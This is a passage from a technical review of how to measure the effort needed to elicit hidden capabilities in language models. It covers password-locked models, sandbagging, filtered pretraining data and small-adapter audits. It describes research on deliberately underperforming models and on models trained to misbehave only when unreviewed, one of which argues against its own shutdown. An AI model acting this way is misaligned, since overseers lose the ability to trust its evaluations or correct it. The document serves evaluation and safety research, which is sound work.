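The label "real" can also go out of date. Before anyone knew about Olmo-3-7B's two opening tokens, an evaluator would reasonably have called many of its wrong answers in mathematics real failures. METR presented its scheme as informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the classes behave as described. Spurious failures are common enough to look for. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and tool-use faults in a review of 6,390 test transcripts.

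METR also asks evaluators to try the whole procedure on a model with known abilities, and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. At the end, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

### Measurements that need deeper access

An evaluator can only imitate an actor who has no more access to the model than the evaluator does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that companies give outside testers into three main kinds. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible words. White-box access lets them read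 and change the model's internal activity and decide what the training rewards.

Their lists make it possible to work out which measures of elicitation cost are available at each level.

| What the evaluator wants to measure | Prompts only | Fine-tuning service | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examples needed for fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes |
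| Parameters to train | No | Only if the service lets users set the adapter's size | Yes |
| Bits absorbed in training | No | Only if the service reports probabilities during training | Yes |
| Effect of steering internal activity | No | No | Yes |

An evaluator who can only prompt the model cannot measure most of the scale. If the company also provides a version that was not trained to refuse, the evaluator can tell refusal from inability and so measure some of the rest. But the effort measured on that version leaves out what an ordinary user would need to get around the refusals.

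As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. They thought companies could easily provide grey-box access, and some companies had already provided parts of it. Wider access makes it easier for secrets to leak, since testers can infer a model's size and design from its output probabilities. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers.

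Time limits, like narrow access, tend to make testers overestimate the effort needed to bring out a capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is roughly the month that METR had in mind. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, a team can run standard prompts but can seldom build new methods or repeat failed runs.

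Access can also widen after the test. If a company opens a fine-tuning service for a model that users could previously only prompt, people may reach capabilities that the first evaluation missed. In October 2024, AISI listed the release of such a service among the reasons to test a model again. Evaluators should therefore report each grade with its date and the access they assumed.

### A worked specification

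An evaluator should write down all these choices before the first run. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which colleagues review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the team starts work with the model. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations.

The specification below is for translation into Faroese. It is an illustration: the numbers are invented, and no result stands behind them.

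| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | Olmo-3-7B before post-training, with 16-bit weights, on the evaluator's own hardware. The file's checksum identifies the version. |
| Capability | Translating English public notices of 10 to 25 words, such as ferry times and weather warnings, into written Faroese. Speech, literature and translation into English are outside the test. |
| Scoring | Two fluent readers judge each translation without knowing which run produced it. It passes if both find the full meaning and no grammatical error. Only the model's first answer counts. |
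| Target score | 70% of the test notices, on the assumption that an editor can correct the rest |
| Actor | A fluent Faroese speaker who can follow a programming tutorial but has never trained a model |
| Access | Full weights |
| Data | Up to 200 notices with translations that the actor writes |
| Budget | 40 hours of work and $100 of rented hardware for each actor, including the search for a method |
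| Task sets | Five pairs for trying things out, 200 pairs from each of three writers who play the actor, and 200 pairs from a fourth writer for the final score. All are new, and no notice appears twice. |
| Prompt | "Translate this notice into Faroese", followed by any examples and then the notice |
| Methods | No examples; the writer's first ten pairs in the prompt; the first 50; all 200. With 50 or 200, the writer sets a fifth aside, tries the others both in the prompt and as training data for an adapter, and keeps whichever method does better on the fifth. |
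| Training settings | LoRA adapter of rank 16 (the rank sets its size) on every linear layer, learning rate 0.0001, batches of eight, three passes through the data, random seed 1 |
| Output settings | Temperature zero, which makes the model choose the likeliest word each time, and at most 200 tokens |
| Failures | The evaluator repairs software faults, reruns the affected notices and logs the repair. Answers in Danish count as failures. |
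| Result | The smallest number of pairs with which all three writers reach the target |
| Records | Date, code, software versions, every prompt and answer, both readers' judgements, hours and money spent, and every method that failed |

The specification uses three writers to test reliability. If only one of them reaches 70% with 50 pairs, the method may depend on that person's examples, and the specification does not count it. The pairs that a writer sets aside to choose between methods count towards the 50 or 200, so the data needed for tuning isn't left out of the figure. The sets also happen to follow NAAIMES's proportions, with about three quarters of the pairs for tuning and a quarter for the final score.

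The ten final runs consist of one without examples and three for each writer. With 200 notices per run, each of the two readers has to judge 2,000 translations, which takes about 17 hours at half a minute each. Near the target, the 95% margin of error on a single run is about six percentage points either way. A run at 67% misses the target under the rule, but the report should give the margin and describe the result as a near miss.

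A second evaluator can repeat the test with the same files, which the first should pass on privately so that they don't end up in another model's training data. Using three new writers would be a harder check. If 200 pairs aren't enough to reach the target, the evaluator records the result as "more than 200 pairs for this actor and budget".

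## Measuring how many examples and training steps are needed

The most direct way to measure how many examples it takes to bring out a capability is to fine-tune fresh copies of the model on larger and larger sets of examples, starting with a few, until the score reaches the target. The evaluator plots the score against the number of examples and reads off the smallest number that was enough.

### Reading a cost from a curve

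Suppose the target score is 70%, and a model scores 58% after training on 50 examples, 66% after 100 and 73% after 200. The evaluator records 200 as the number of examples needed. The smallest sufficient number for this method probably lies between 101 and 200, and more runs can narrow the range. Going from 10 to 20 examples usually matters more than going from 1,010 to 1,020, so it makes sense to roughly double the number each time.

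Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, drew such curves for 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples of each task. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved at first and then rose sharply. An evaluator who stops at 100 examples and sees a flat line therefore can't tell whether the capability is absent or needs more examples. The score before training was a poor guide to how much data a task needed, since tasks with similar scores could need very different amounts.

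Scores sometimes drop as the training set grows. When they did, Je and Raffel kept the best score from any smaller set, because a sensible user would train on less data. But this rule also keeps scores that were high by chance. If a model reaches the target score with 100 examples, an evaluator should draw several new sets of 100 and check that the model reaches the target with those too.

Training steps are a different unit. In one step the model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its weights once, so

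steps = examples × passes through the data ÷ examples per batch.

In the Faroese specification, a writer with 200 pairs trains on 160 of them for three passes in batches of eight, which takes 60 steps. Batches of 16 would halve the number of steps without saving the writer any work. The number of examples is therefore a better measure for someone who has to write each one, while the number of steps matters more to someone who already has the data and is paying for the hardware.

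### The password-locked experiments

Nobody knows how well an ordinary model could perform if its capabilities were fully brought out. With Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models, the experimenters hid the capability themselves, so they can measure it by typing the password.

Greenblatt and Roger made a locked model by training it to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The strong model and the locked model usually started from the same pretrained model of about seven billion parameters, so the locked model had the capacity to match the strong one. The weak model was usually Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters. They put a wrong password in 80% of the training prompts that called for weak answers, presumably so that only the right one would unlock the model.

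The researchers used four main tasks: writing programs (3,837 problems), solving competition mathematics (12,500), explaining what is wrong with a faulty program (3,726) and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects (15,439). They set aside 30% of the problems for elicitation and another 20% for scoring. They did not use the password during elicitation.

When the answers were long, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 was hardly better than training on four. In a 2024 talk, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, the co-author Krasheninnikov said that eight examples recovered most of the hidden performance in mathematics. MMLU took a few hundred. Many passes through the data worked best for these small sets, so training on even one example can take many steps.

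Explaining faulty programs was a partial exception. The score rose quickly but stopped well below what the model could do with the password, however many reference explanations it trained on. Training on demonstrations from the strong model brought the score much closer to that level, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. A curve that flattens early may therefore show the limit of the demonstrations, with more ability still hidden in the model.

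The experimenters then trained the model on 512 demonstrations from only part of a task, such as one branch of mathematics or one level of difficulty, and scored it on the rest. In mathematics this unlocked everything. It usually worked even when each part had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. When they locked one model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either helped with both. Transfer between the subjects of MMLU was less even. A grader should therefore count every example used in training, because counting only examples of the target task can give zero when examples of a neighbouring task unlocked the capability.

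Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the experimenters trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in all. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and explanations if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model imitating it produced few correct answers to reward, and the results were worse. A model locked to produce random text gave no good answers to train on. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often produced a high score in fewer steps.

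Counting demonstrations leaves out most of the work in reinforcement learning, so an evaluator should instead report the number of scored attempts and how often the model succeeded before training.

Oddly, training the locked model on the weak model's answers also slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks. The lock seems so fragile that almost any training disturbs it a little. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but evaluators should check for it in their own tests. A control run on poor answers takes little effort and shows how much of a gain comes from the content of the good ones.

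### What an artificial lock leaves untested

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is for capabilities that are dormant for other reasons. Greenblatt and Roger had just trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been easy to bring out. They point out that fixing ordinary elicitation failures may take many more examples when good answers are less prominent in the model.

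The experimenters tested part of this worry on a toy problem in which models with only 18 million parameters applied a sequence of simple functions to numbers. Models trained under the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the amount was still small. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much more data a large language model might need, since they could not afford to pretrain one under a lock.

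Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, give a reason to think that a password lock is unusually easy to overcome. They compared the internal activity of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in their locked and unlocked states. When they gradually moved the smallest model's activity from the locked state towards the unlocked one, its accuracy stayed at the locked level until about 60% of the way across, then jumped. Setting the activity directly to its unlocked value recovered 94 to 101% of the accuracy gap between the two states across the eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did, without changing the weights.

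The lock is more like a block on an intact ability than a gap in what the model has learned, which may explain why one demonstration can remove it. A model with patchy knowledge of Faroese has no single block to remove, so the same number of examples might help it very little. Le and colleagues found the same structure in models that reinforcement learning had taught to answer wrongly whenever a prompt looked like a test, so passwords aren't the only cause. In both cases, though, someone had deliberately trained the models to withhold answers they could give. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be harder to bring out in models that underperform because of goals acquired in training or reasoning within a conversation.

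Locked models are therefore most useful for finding bad elicitation methods. A method that can't unlock a capability the model is known to have deserves little trust elsewhere, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a naturally dormant capability. Supervised fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations has done well enough on these tests that *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted method.

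### Filtered training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a capability by removing the relevant material from its pretraining data. If this works, the model has to learn the capability during later fine-tuning, and the curve should rise slowly. Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether it does.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a framework called BioRiskEval to test Evo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences whose developers had left a large class of viruses out of its training data. The framework's simplest measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next symbol in a sequence. After 50 steps of further training, perplexity on an excluded group closely related to the new training data had fallen to the level of harmless sequences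 from the original training. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

That figure covers only the easiest of their tests. On one more distantly related group, the model improved by about 20% after 1,000 steps but still did worse than on the harmless sequences. On another, it showed no significant improvement after 2,000 steps. Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model ranked the measured effects of mutations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. Its average score rose from 0.034 to 0.164, but only after 2,000 steps and 28.9 processor-hours. They call the result modest and do not think malicious users could readily exploit it.

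O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and then pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models substantially resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. That was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after pretraining, which earlier researchers had consistently undone within several hundred steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues measured resistance with questions about related knowledge that is not itself dangerous.

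| | Wei and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Genetic sequences, 7 billion parameters | English text, 6.9 billion parameters |
| Longest fine-tuning | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Tokens processed | About 512 million | About 305 million |
| Computation | 28.9 H100-hours | About 34 H200-hours |
| Result | Fast recovery on close relatives, little or none on distant ones, a modest gain in ranking mutations | Substantial resistance throughout |

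Comparing 50 steps with 10,000 exaggerates the difference. Wei and colleagues used about 256,000 tokens per step, compared with about 33,000 for O'Brien and colleagues, so 50 steps in the first study processed as many tokens as about 390 in the second. The tokens aren't quite comparable either, because a token is a single letter of genetic code in one study and a word or part of a word in the other. The longest runs in the two studies used similar amounts of computation.

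The tests also differ in how much new information a model has to learn. Closely related viruses have similar sequences, so a model that learns to predict some of them can predict the others. But learning the answer to one biology question often doesn't help a model answer the next. Wei and colleagues' results are less dramatic on tests that are further from the training data, which fits this explanation.

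Filtering may also have left more capability behind in Evo 2. Without fine-tuning the model, Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to its internal activity and got a score of 0.159 for ranking mutations, on most of the same measurements. Fine-tuning the model as well hardly improved the score. Part of the ability was therefore apparently dormant rather than absent, even though nobody had trained the model on those viruses. Bringing it out took no training steps but several thousand laboratory measurements, so a count of steps alone can be misleading.

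O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. Their models lacked the filtered facts but could still use them when a passage in the prompt supplied them. A search engine might also supply them.

It is debatable whether 10,000 steps should count as hard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't many, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, since the data sets and tests they relied on reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for an attacker without such data, while an attacker who has it can do the training cheaply, in 17 hours on two processors.

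Later experiments found a smaller advantage for filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models with 1.8 billion parameters needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover after document filtering as after RMU, a method of making a finished model unlearn a topic. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents raised this to 13 times. This study compared filtering with a different safeguard than O'Brien and colleagues did, and measured success by how well the models predicted text, so the two sets of multiples needn't match. Both studies support the view that unlearning mostly hides a capability, while removing the data makes it harder to restore.

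A model may also need more examples or training steps to relearn a capability because a safeguard has damaged the model generally. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining made relearning take substantially more tokens than filtering did, but it also weakened medical ability beyond the targeted documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) accounts for such damage by comparing models that started with equal general performance. It found that a model trained with its method, which confines unwanted knowledge to particular parts of the model, took about as many steps to recover that knowledge as a model trained on weakly filtered data. Graders who compare safeguards should also match models on general performance.

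### Predicting the number in advance

Measuring a whole curve is expensive, mostly because somebody has to label the examples. Je and Raffel developed a way to estimate the curve for a new task from 32 labelled examples, without fine-tuning the model on that task.

They first reduce each curve to one number, the area under it. They express the score as performance gap recovered, where the ceiling is human performance or the best observed score, whichever is higher, and they put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. An area near 1 means that a few examples were enough, and an area near 0 means that the score hardly improved until nearly all the data was used.

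To predict the area, they run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and pick 32 from the tenth on which it is least confident. After labelling these, they calculate for each one its gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the model's weights. If the directions agree, one example helps with the others and the model should learn quickly. If they conflict, it will probably need more data. Je and Raffel take the median agreement over all pairs and convert it into a predicted area with a straight-line formula fitted to other tasks. The predicted curve is then

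share of the gap closed = xᵖ, where p = (1 − area) ÷ area,

and x is the position on the logarithmic scale, from 0 at the start to 1 at 5,000 examples.

The average error in the area was 0.086, or 8.6% of the full scale. Other quick measures had errors between 0.124 and 0.133. But a small error in the area can cause a large error in the estimated number of examples. Suppose the predicted area is 0.5, the target is 80% of the gap, and the scale starts at one example. The formula then gives about 910 examples. If the true area is 0.586, the correct number is about 500, and if it is 0.414, about 1,440. The method can separate a task that needs dozens of examples from one that needs thousands, but it isn't accurate enough to grade a model that falls near a boundary between grades.

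The prediction saves a good deal of labelling. To reach 90% of human performance, a developer using it labelled about 700 more examples than necessary on average and needed one extra training run. Labelling all 5,000 at the outset would have wasted about 2,600. Adding examples gradually would have wasted none but taken five extra runs.

This method is especially hard for graders to use because the straight-line formula differs between model families. To calibrate it for a new model, an evaluator would need full curves on a range of tasks, which would take about 210 training runs for 30 tasks at seven sizes. After that, predictions for further tasks take little compute. The method therefore suits grading one model on many tasks better than grading many new models on one task. It also fails when the model never approaches human performance. On MMLU and a large set of medical examination questions,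 scores stayed below about 75% of the human level even with 10,000 examples, and the predictions got worse.

An earlier study used fine-tuning curves to predict what future models would do. Some capabilities are *emergent*, meaning that models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain quality, and then start to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning moves this point towards weaker models, and that more data moves it further. They measured a model's quality by its pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, and described the movement with the formula

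E(D) = k × (log D)ᵅ + C.

Here D is the amount of fine-tuning data, E(D) is the loss at which a model trained on that much data starts to beat chance, and k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. A higher E means that a weaker model can beat chance. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained versions of the open model OpenLLaMA on different amounts of data, fitted the formula, and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to predict how good a model would have to be to beat chance from the prompt alone. On four standard tests the prediction was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the right value, and in some cases it worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

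Graders could invert the formula to find, from a model's loss, the least data that should lift the model above chance, though this is a low target for most purposes. OpenLLaMA models of different sizes but equal loss behaved alike after fine-tuning. However, the contrast between Qwen and Llama on Countdown suggests that the formula may not transfer between model families.

### What one example is worth

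The main weakness of counting examples is that one good example can carry more information than a hundred poor ones. Krasheninnikov says this is why MMLU took so many more examples than mathematics. A multiple-choice answer gives the model about one token to learn from, while a worked solution shows it a whole chain of reasoning. A grader who compares 300 examples on MMLU with four on mathematics may mostly be measuring the length of the answers.

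The quality of the demonstrations matters even when the task and format stay the same. When Greenblatt and Roger used demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models became better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Four good demonstrations might be enough to reach a high target that no number of Llama-7B's would have reached. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model opposite grades just because their demonstrations differed in quality.

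Evaluators can limit the problem by using the same examples for every model they compare, though this favours models that can easily imitate those particular examples. They should report who wrote the examples, how long the answers are and how the examples were selected, and repeat each run with different random draws. Measuring the bits of information a model absorbs, instead of the number of examples, would account for some of these differences.

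## Measuring how many parameters must be trained

Fine-tuning usually adjusts millions or billions of a model's parameters. An evaluator can instead train only a few and measure how much of the model's best performance this recovers. If a few dozen are enough, the model probably already had the capability, because a few dozen numbers can't hold much new knowledge.

Thirteen parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, enough for 26 characters of English text. That is far too little to hold instructions for solving mathematics problems. If a model solves many more problems after a change of that size, nearly everything it uses to solve them must come from the parameters that stayed the same.

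A large count is weaker evidence, because the capability may be absent or the training method may make poor use of the parameters it is allowed to change. Like a count of examples, a count of parameters is therefore an upper bound on how many are needed.

### The recovery curve

Elizabeth Donoway and nine co-authors tested this idea in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. They trained only randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned model this recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The best existing methods for fine-tuning few parameters train several orders of magnitude more than 10 to 100.

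Choosing the parameters at random makes their number a more accurate measure of how much information training supplies. An experimenter who hand-picked ten useful parameters would be supplying information about the task that a count of ten leaves out. Picking one parameter out of seven billion takes about 33 bits of information, twice the 16 bits needed to store its new value. A well-chosen set might, however, bring out the capability with fewer parameters than a random one.

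The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, for reasoning models, and when the models could use more computation to answer. The authors explain it with a simplified picture in which each trained parameter helps the model reach knowledge it already has. They suggest the number of parameters as a potential way to separate elicitation from teaching, though a grader would still have to choose a cutoff between the two.

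A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. One standard way to write such a curve, with the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, is

share of the gap recovered = 1 ÷ (1 + (N₅₀ ÷ N)ˢ).

Here N is the number of trained parameters, N₅₀ is the number that recovers half the gap, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. To find the number needed for a particular share, one rearranges the formula:

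N = N₅₀ × (share ÷ (1 − share))^(1/s).

For a hypothetical model that scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, with N₅₀ = 100 and s = 0.64, the curve gives these values.

| Trained parameters | Share of the gap recovered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 31% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 77% |

The model needs 100 trained parameters to recover half the gap, about 1,240 to recover five sixths of it (a target score of 70%), and about 10,000 to recover 95%. Recovering 99% would take about 131,000, 13 times as many as 95%, so a grader who requires nearly full recovery will mostly be measuring the flat top of the curve.

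The target can also change which of two models looks easier to elicit. If a second invented model has N₅₀ = 300 and s = 1, it needs three times as many parameters as the first to recover half the gap, but only 5,700 to recover 95%, compared with the first model's 10,000. Reporting N₅₀ alone would hide this, so an evaluator should report both N₅₀ and s, or the whole curve. Because a random draw of ten parameters may be lucky, the evaluator should also repeat the small runs with new draws.

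### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) combined very small adapters with reinforcement learning. Ordinary LoRA adapters can't be made that small, because LoRA adds two thin matrices to each weight matrix it adapts, and these grow with the width of the model. Even at rank 1, the smallest setting, LoRA trains about three million parameters in Meta's Llama 3 8B. The rank-16 adapter in the Faroese specification would train 16 times as many on that model.

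Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix W into components and keeps the few strongest, which stay frozen. It then trains only a short list of numbers, v₁ to vᵤ, that control how to recombine them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V hold the frozen components, and the P's are fixed random matrices that turn the short list into a small grid of mixing weights. Different layers can share one list. If all layers share a list with one entry, the whole model has a single trainable parameter.

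In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The model scored 76% before training. Training a single parameter raised the score by about four points, training 13 raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

The size of the gain depends on the starting score, however. In a second set of experiments, for which Morris and colleagues took the starting scores from earlier research, the same model began at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of under four points instead of 15. Some of the larger gain may have come from fixing a poor test set-up, such as a confusing answer format. That would still count as elicitation, but of something less impressive than reasoning.

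The second set is more convincing because it includes harder problems. The models trained on 8,523 difficult problems and then took six mathematics tests. The table shows the share of the gap each adapter recovered, calculated from the average scores Morris and colleagues report. The 3B model's adapter sizes differ slightly and are listed second in the first column.

| Parameters trained (7B / 3B) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
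|---|---|---|---|
| 13 / 16 | 66% | not given | 29% |
| 49 / 63 | 62% | not given | 47% |
| 196 / 252 | 87% | 29% | 80% |
| 392 / 504 | 95% | 70% | 88% |
| 6,272 / 8,064 | 91% | 70% | 82% |
| 100,352 / 129,024 | 96% | 80% | 93% |

The smaller model recovers less with the smallest adapters. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models generally needed fewer parameters to come within 5% of their full fine-tuning performance. The mathematics version seems the hardest of the three to elicit, partly because recovery is measured as a share of the gain from full fine-tuning, which was much larger for this model. With 392 parameters it gained 15.6 points on average, more than the 14.1 that the ordinary 7B version gained. The shares sometimes fall as the adapter grows, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

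Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen also responded much better to reinforcement learning on Countdown. But Morris and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If so, training a few parameters may bring out remembered solutions instead of a general ability to reason. Both were in the model beforehand, so the parameter count can't be used to distinguish them, and an evaluator would need to test the model on new problems. The experiments also covered only mathematics, so they don't show that training 13 parameters would do much for other tasks, such as legal writing.

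Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers needed an adapter 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The 7B model fine-tuned this way reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues suggest a reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce every word of a demonstration, including phrasing irrelevant to the answer, and nothing in the training signal marks which details matter. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. Features that help will tend to occur in successful attempts, while irrelevant ones average out. A small adapter can store the little that remains, which may be mostly style, such as a habit of writing longer solutions, with the mathematics already in the frozen weights. The two opening tokens that Wang and colleagues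 found for Olmo-3-7B may have worked in a similar way.

The method that trains the fewest parameters may therefore not be the one that needs the fewest examples. Greenblatt and Roger unlocked some models with a single demonstration, and found reinforcement learning less reliable. Supervised fine-tuning is easier for an attacker who has a few excellent demonstrations and no limit on adapter size. Reinforcement learning works far better if the adapter has to be tiny, but it needs many attempts and a way to score them. Any grade based on parameter count therefore has to be reported with the training method used.

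Two other studies, both on larger models, suggest that a somewhat bigger adapter is enough even with demonstrations. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 samples of DeepSeek R1's reasoning brought out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such samples. A rank-1 adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning also produced substantial gains in 32B models. Ward, Riechers and Shai found that a rank-1 adapter on a 32B Qwen model reached 73 to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tests. That range appears to compare raw scores without subtracting the original model's score, so the adapter may have closed a smaller share of the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one.

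At this size, 0.03% is about ten million parameters, which is too many to rule out on storage space alone that training taught the model something new. The argument that the ability was dormant rests more on the 29 samples, which are too few to teach reasoning from scratch. The 7B model's failure with these samples doesn't show that it lacked the ability, because Morris and colleagues improved a 7B model from the same family by training 13 parameters with a different method.

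What counts as one parameter varies between methods. One TinyLoRA parameter can shift weights throughout the model, so 13 of them may not be comparable with 13 parameters that an experimenter picks at random. Precision also matters: when Morris and colleagues compared adapters of equal size in bytes, those with 32-bit parameters did better than those with twice as many 16-bit parameters. Donoway and colleagues note that it is unclear how the number of parameters relates to the effective complexity of what a model learns, which is one reason they count bits of absorbed information instead.

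### Looking for hidden behaviours

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts training for a different purpose: to find out whether a model has a tendency that appears only in situations an auditor is unlikely to try. Such a tendency concerns behaviour more than capability, because almost any good language model can write an angry reply or falsely claim to have run a program, but some are much more inclined to do so.

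The auditor collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them for 100 steps, updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. Every ten steps, another language model scores how strongly the answers to new prompts show the behaviour. The auditor repeats this with other fractions and with all the parameters, and then calculates

Recovered Elicitability = score with a fraction trained ÷ score with all trained.

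Unlike performance gap recovered, Recovered Elicitability does not subtract the starting score. If a model scores 30 before training, 40 with a fraction of its parameters trained and 80 with all of them trained, its Recovered Elicitability is 0.5, but it has recovered only a fifth of the gap. The two measures agree when the model hardly shows the behaviour before training, which is the case the method is meant for.

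The ratio means little without a comparison, because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. The auditor therefore runs the same training on *control models*, which are similar in size and, as far as anyone knows, lack the behaviour. The auditor also trains the suspect model on *control datasets* for other behaviours that it probably doesn't have.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five models they had trained to misbehave only when told in the prompt that nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. They also trained a control for each that always behaved well. Ten existing attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, could not distinguish the two groups. When they trained 5% of each model's parameters on open examples of the bad behaviour, all five misbehaving models picked it up more strongly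 than their controls.

They also tested seven models that other teams had built from Qwen3-14B, and could tell each one apart from Qwen3-14B using examples that were related to its hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. For one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. An auditor will seldom guess a behaviour exactly, so being able to use related examples makes the method more practical. However, the researchers had chosen the seven models partly because they showed their behaviours clearly.

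The next tests used models that nobody had trained to hide anything. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, Recovered Elicitability was 0.64 for false claims of having run code and 0.00 for the other two.

The controls may exaggerate this difference. Developers usually train models hard not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and that training may be why Qwen resisted those examples. A test on Google's Gemma3-27b-it used more neutral controls, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and teaching it to do so required training fewer parameters than teaching it either control. Training 5% of the parameters was enough for distress in that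 test, but Gemma needed 15 to 25% in a comparison with other models. The right fraction therefore seems hard to choose in advance, even for one model and one behaviour.

The fraction of parameters trained is important because with too few, neither the suspect nor the control learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour. For most of the five purpose-built models, the difference between suspect and control was greatest when 3 to 10% of parameters were trained, but for one that left tasks unfinished it was greatest at 10 to 50%, so an auditor who tries only one fraction could easily miss a hidden behaviour.

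It is too early to rely on the method for audits. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other audit methods in a realistic setting, and they don't know how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it. Auditors also can't tell from a positive result which situations trigger the behaviour.

Graders could use the same kind of controls for capabilities, though Kane and colleagues did not test this. To find out whether a model has dormant Faroese, an evaluator could train separate small adapters on translations into Faroese and into an invented language of similar difficulty. If the model needs far fewer parameters for Faroese, it probably knew some already. If it needs about as many for both, the training is more likely to be teaching it Faroese. This would be more informative than a fixed limit on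 the number of parameters, because the control shows roughly how many that model needs to learn a language it doesn't know.

### Why a small count can be expensive

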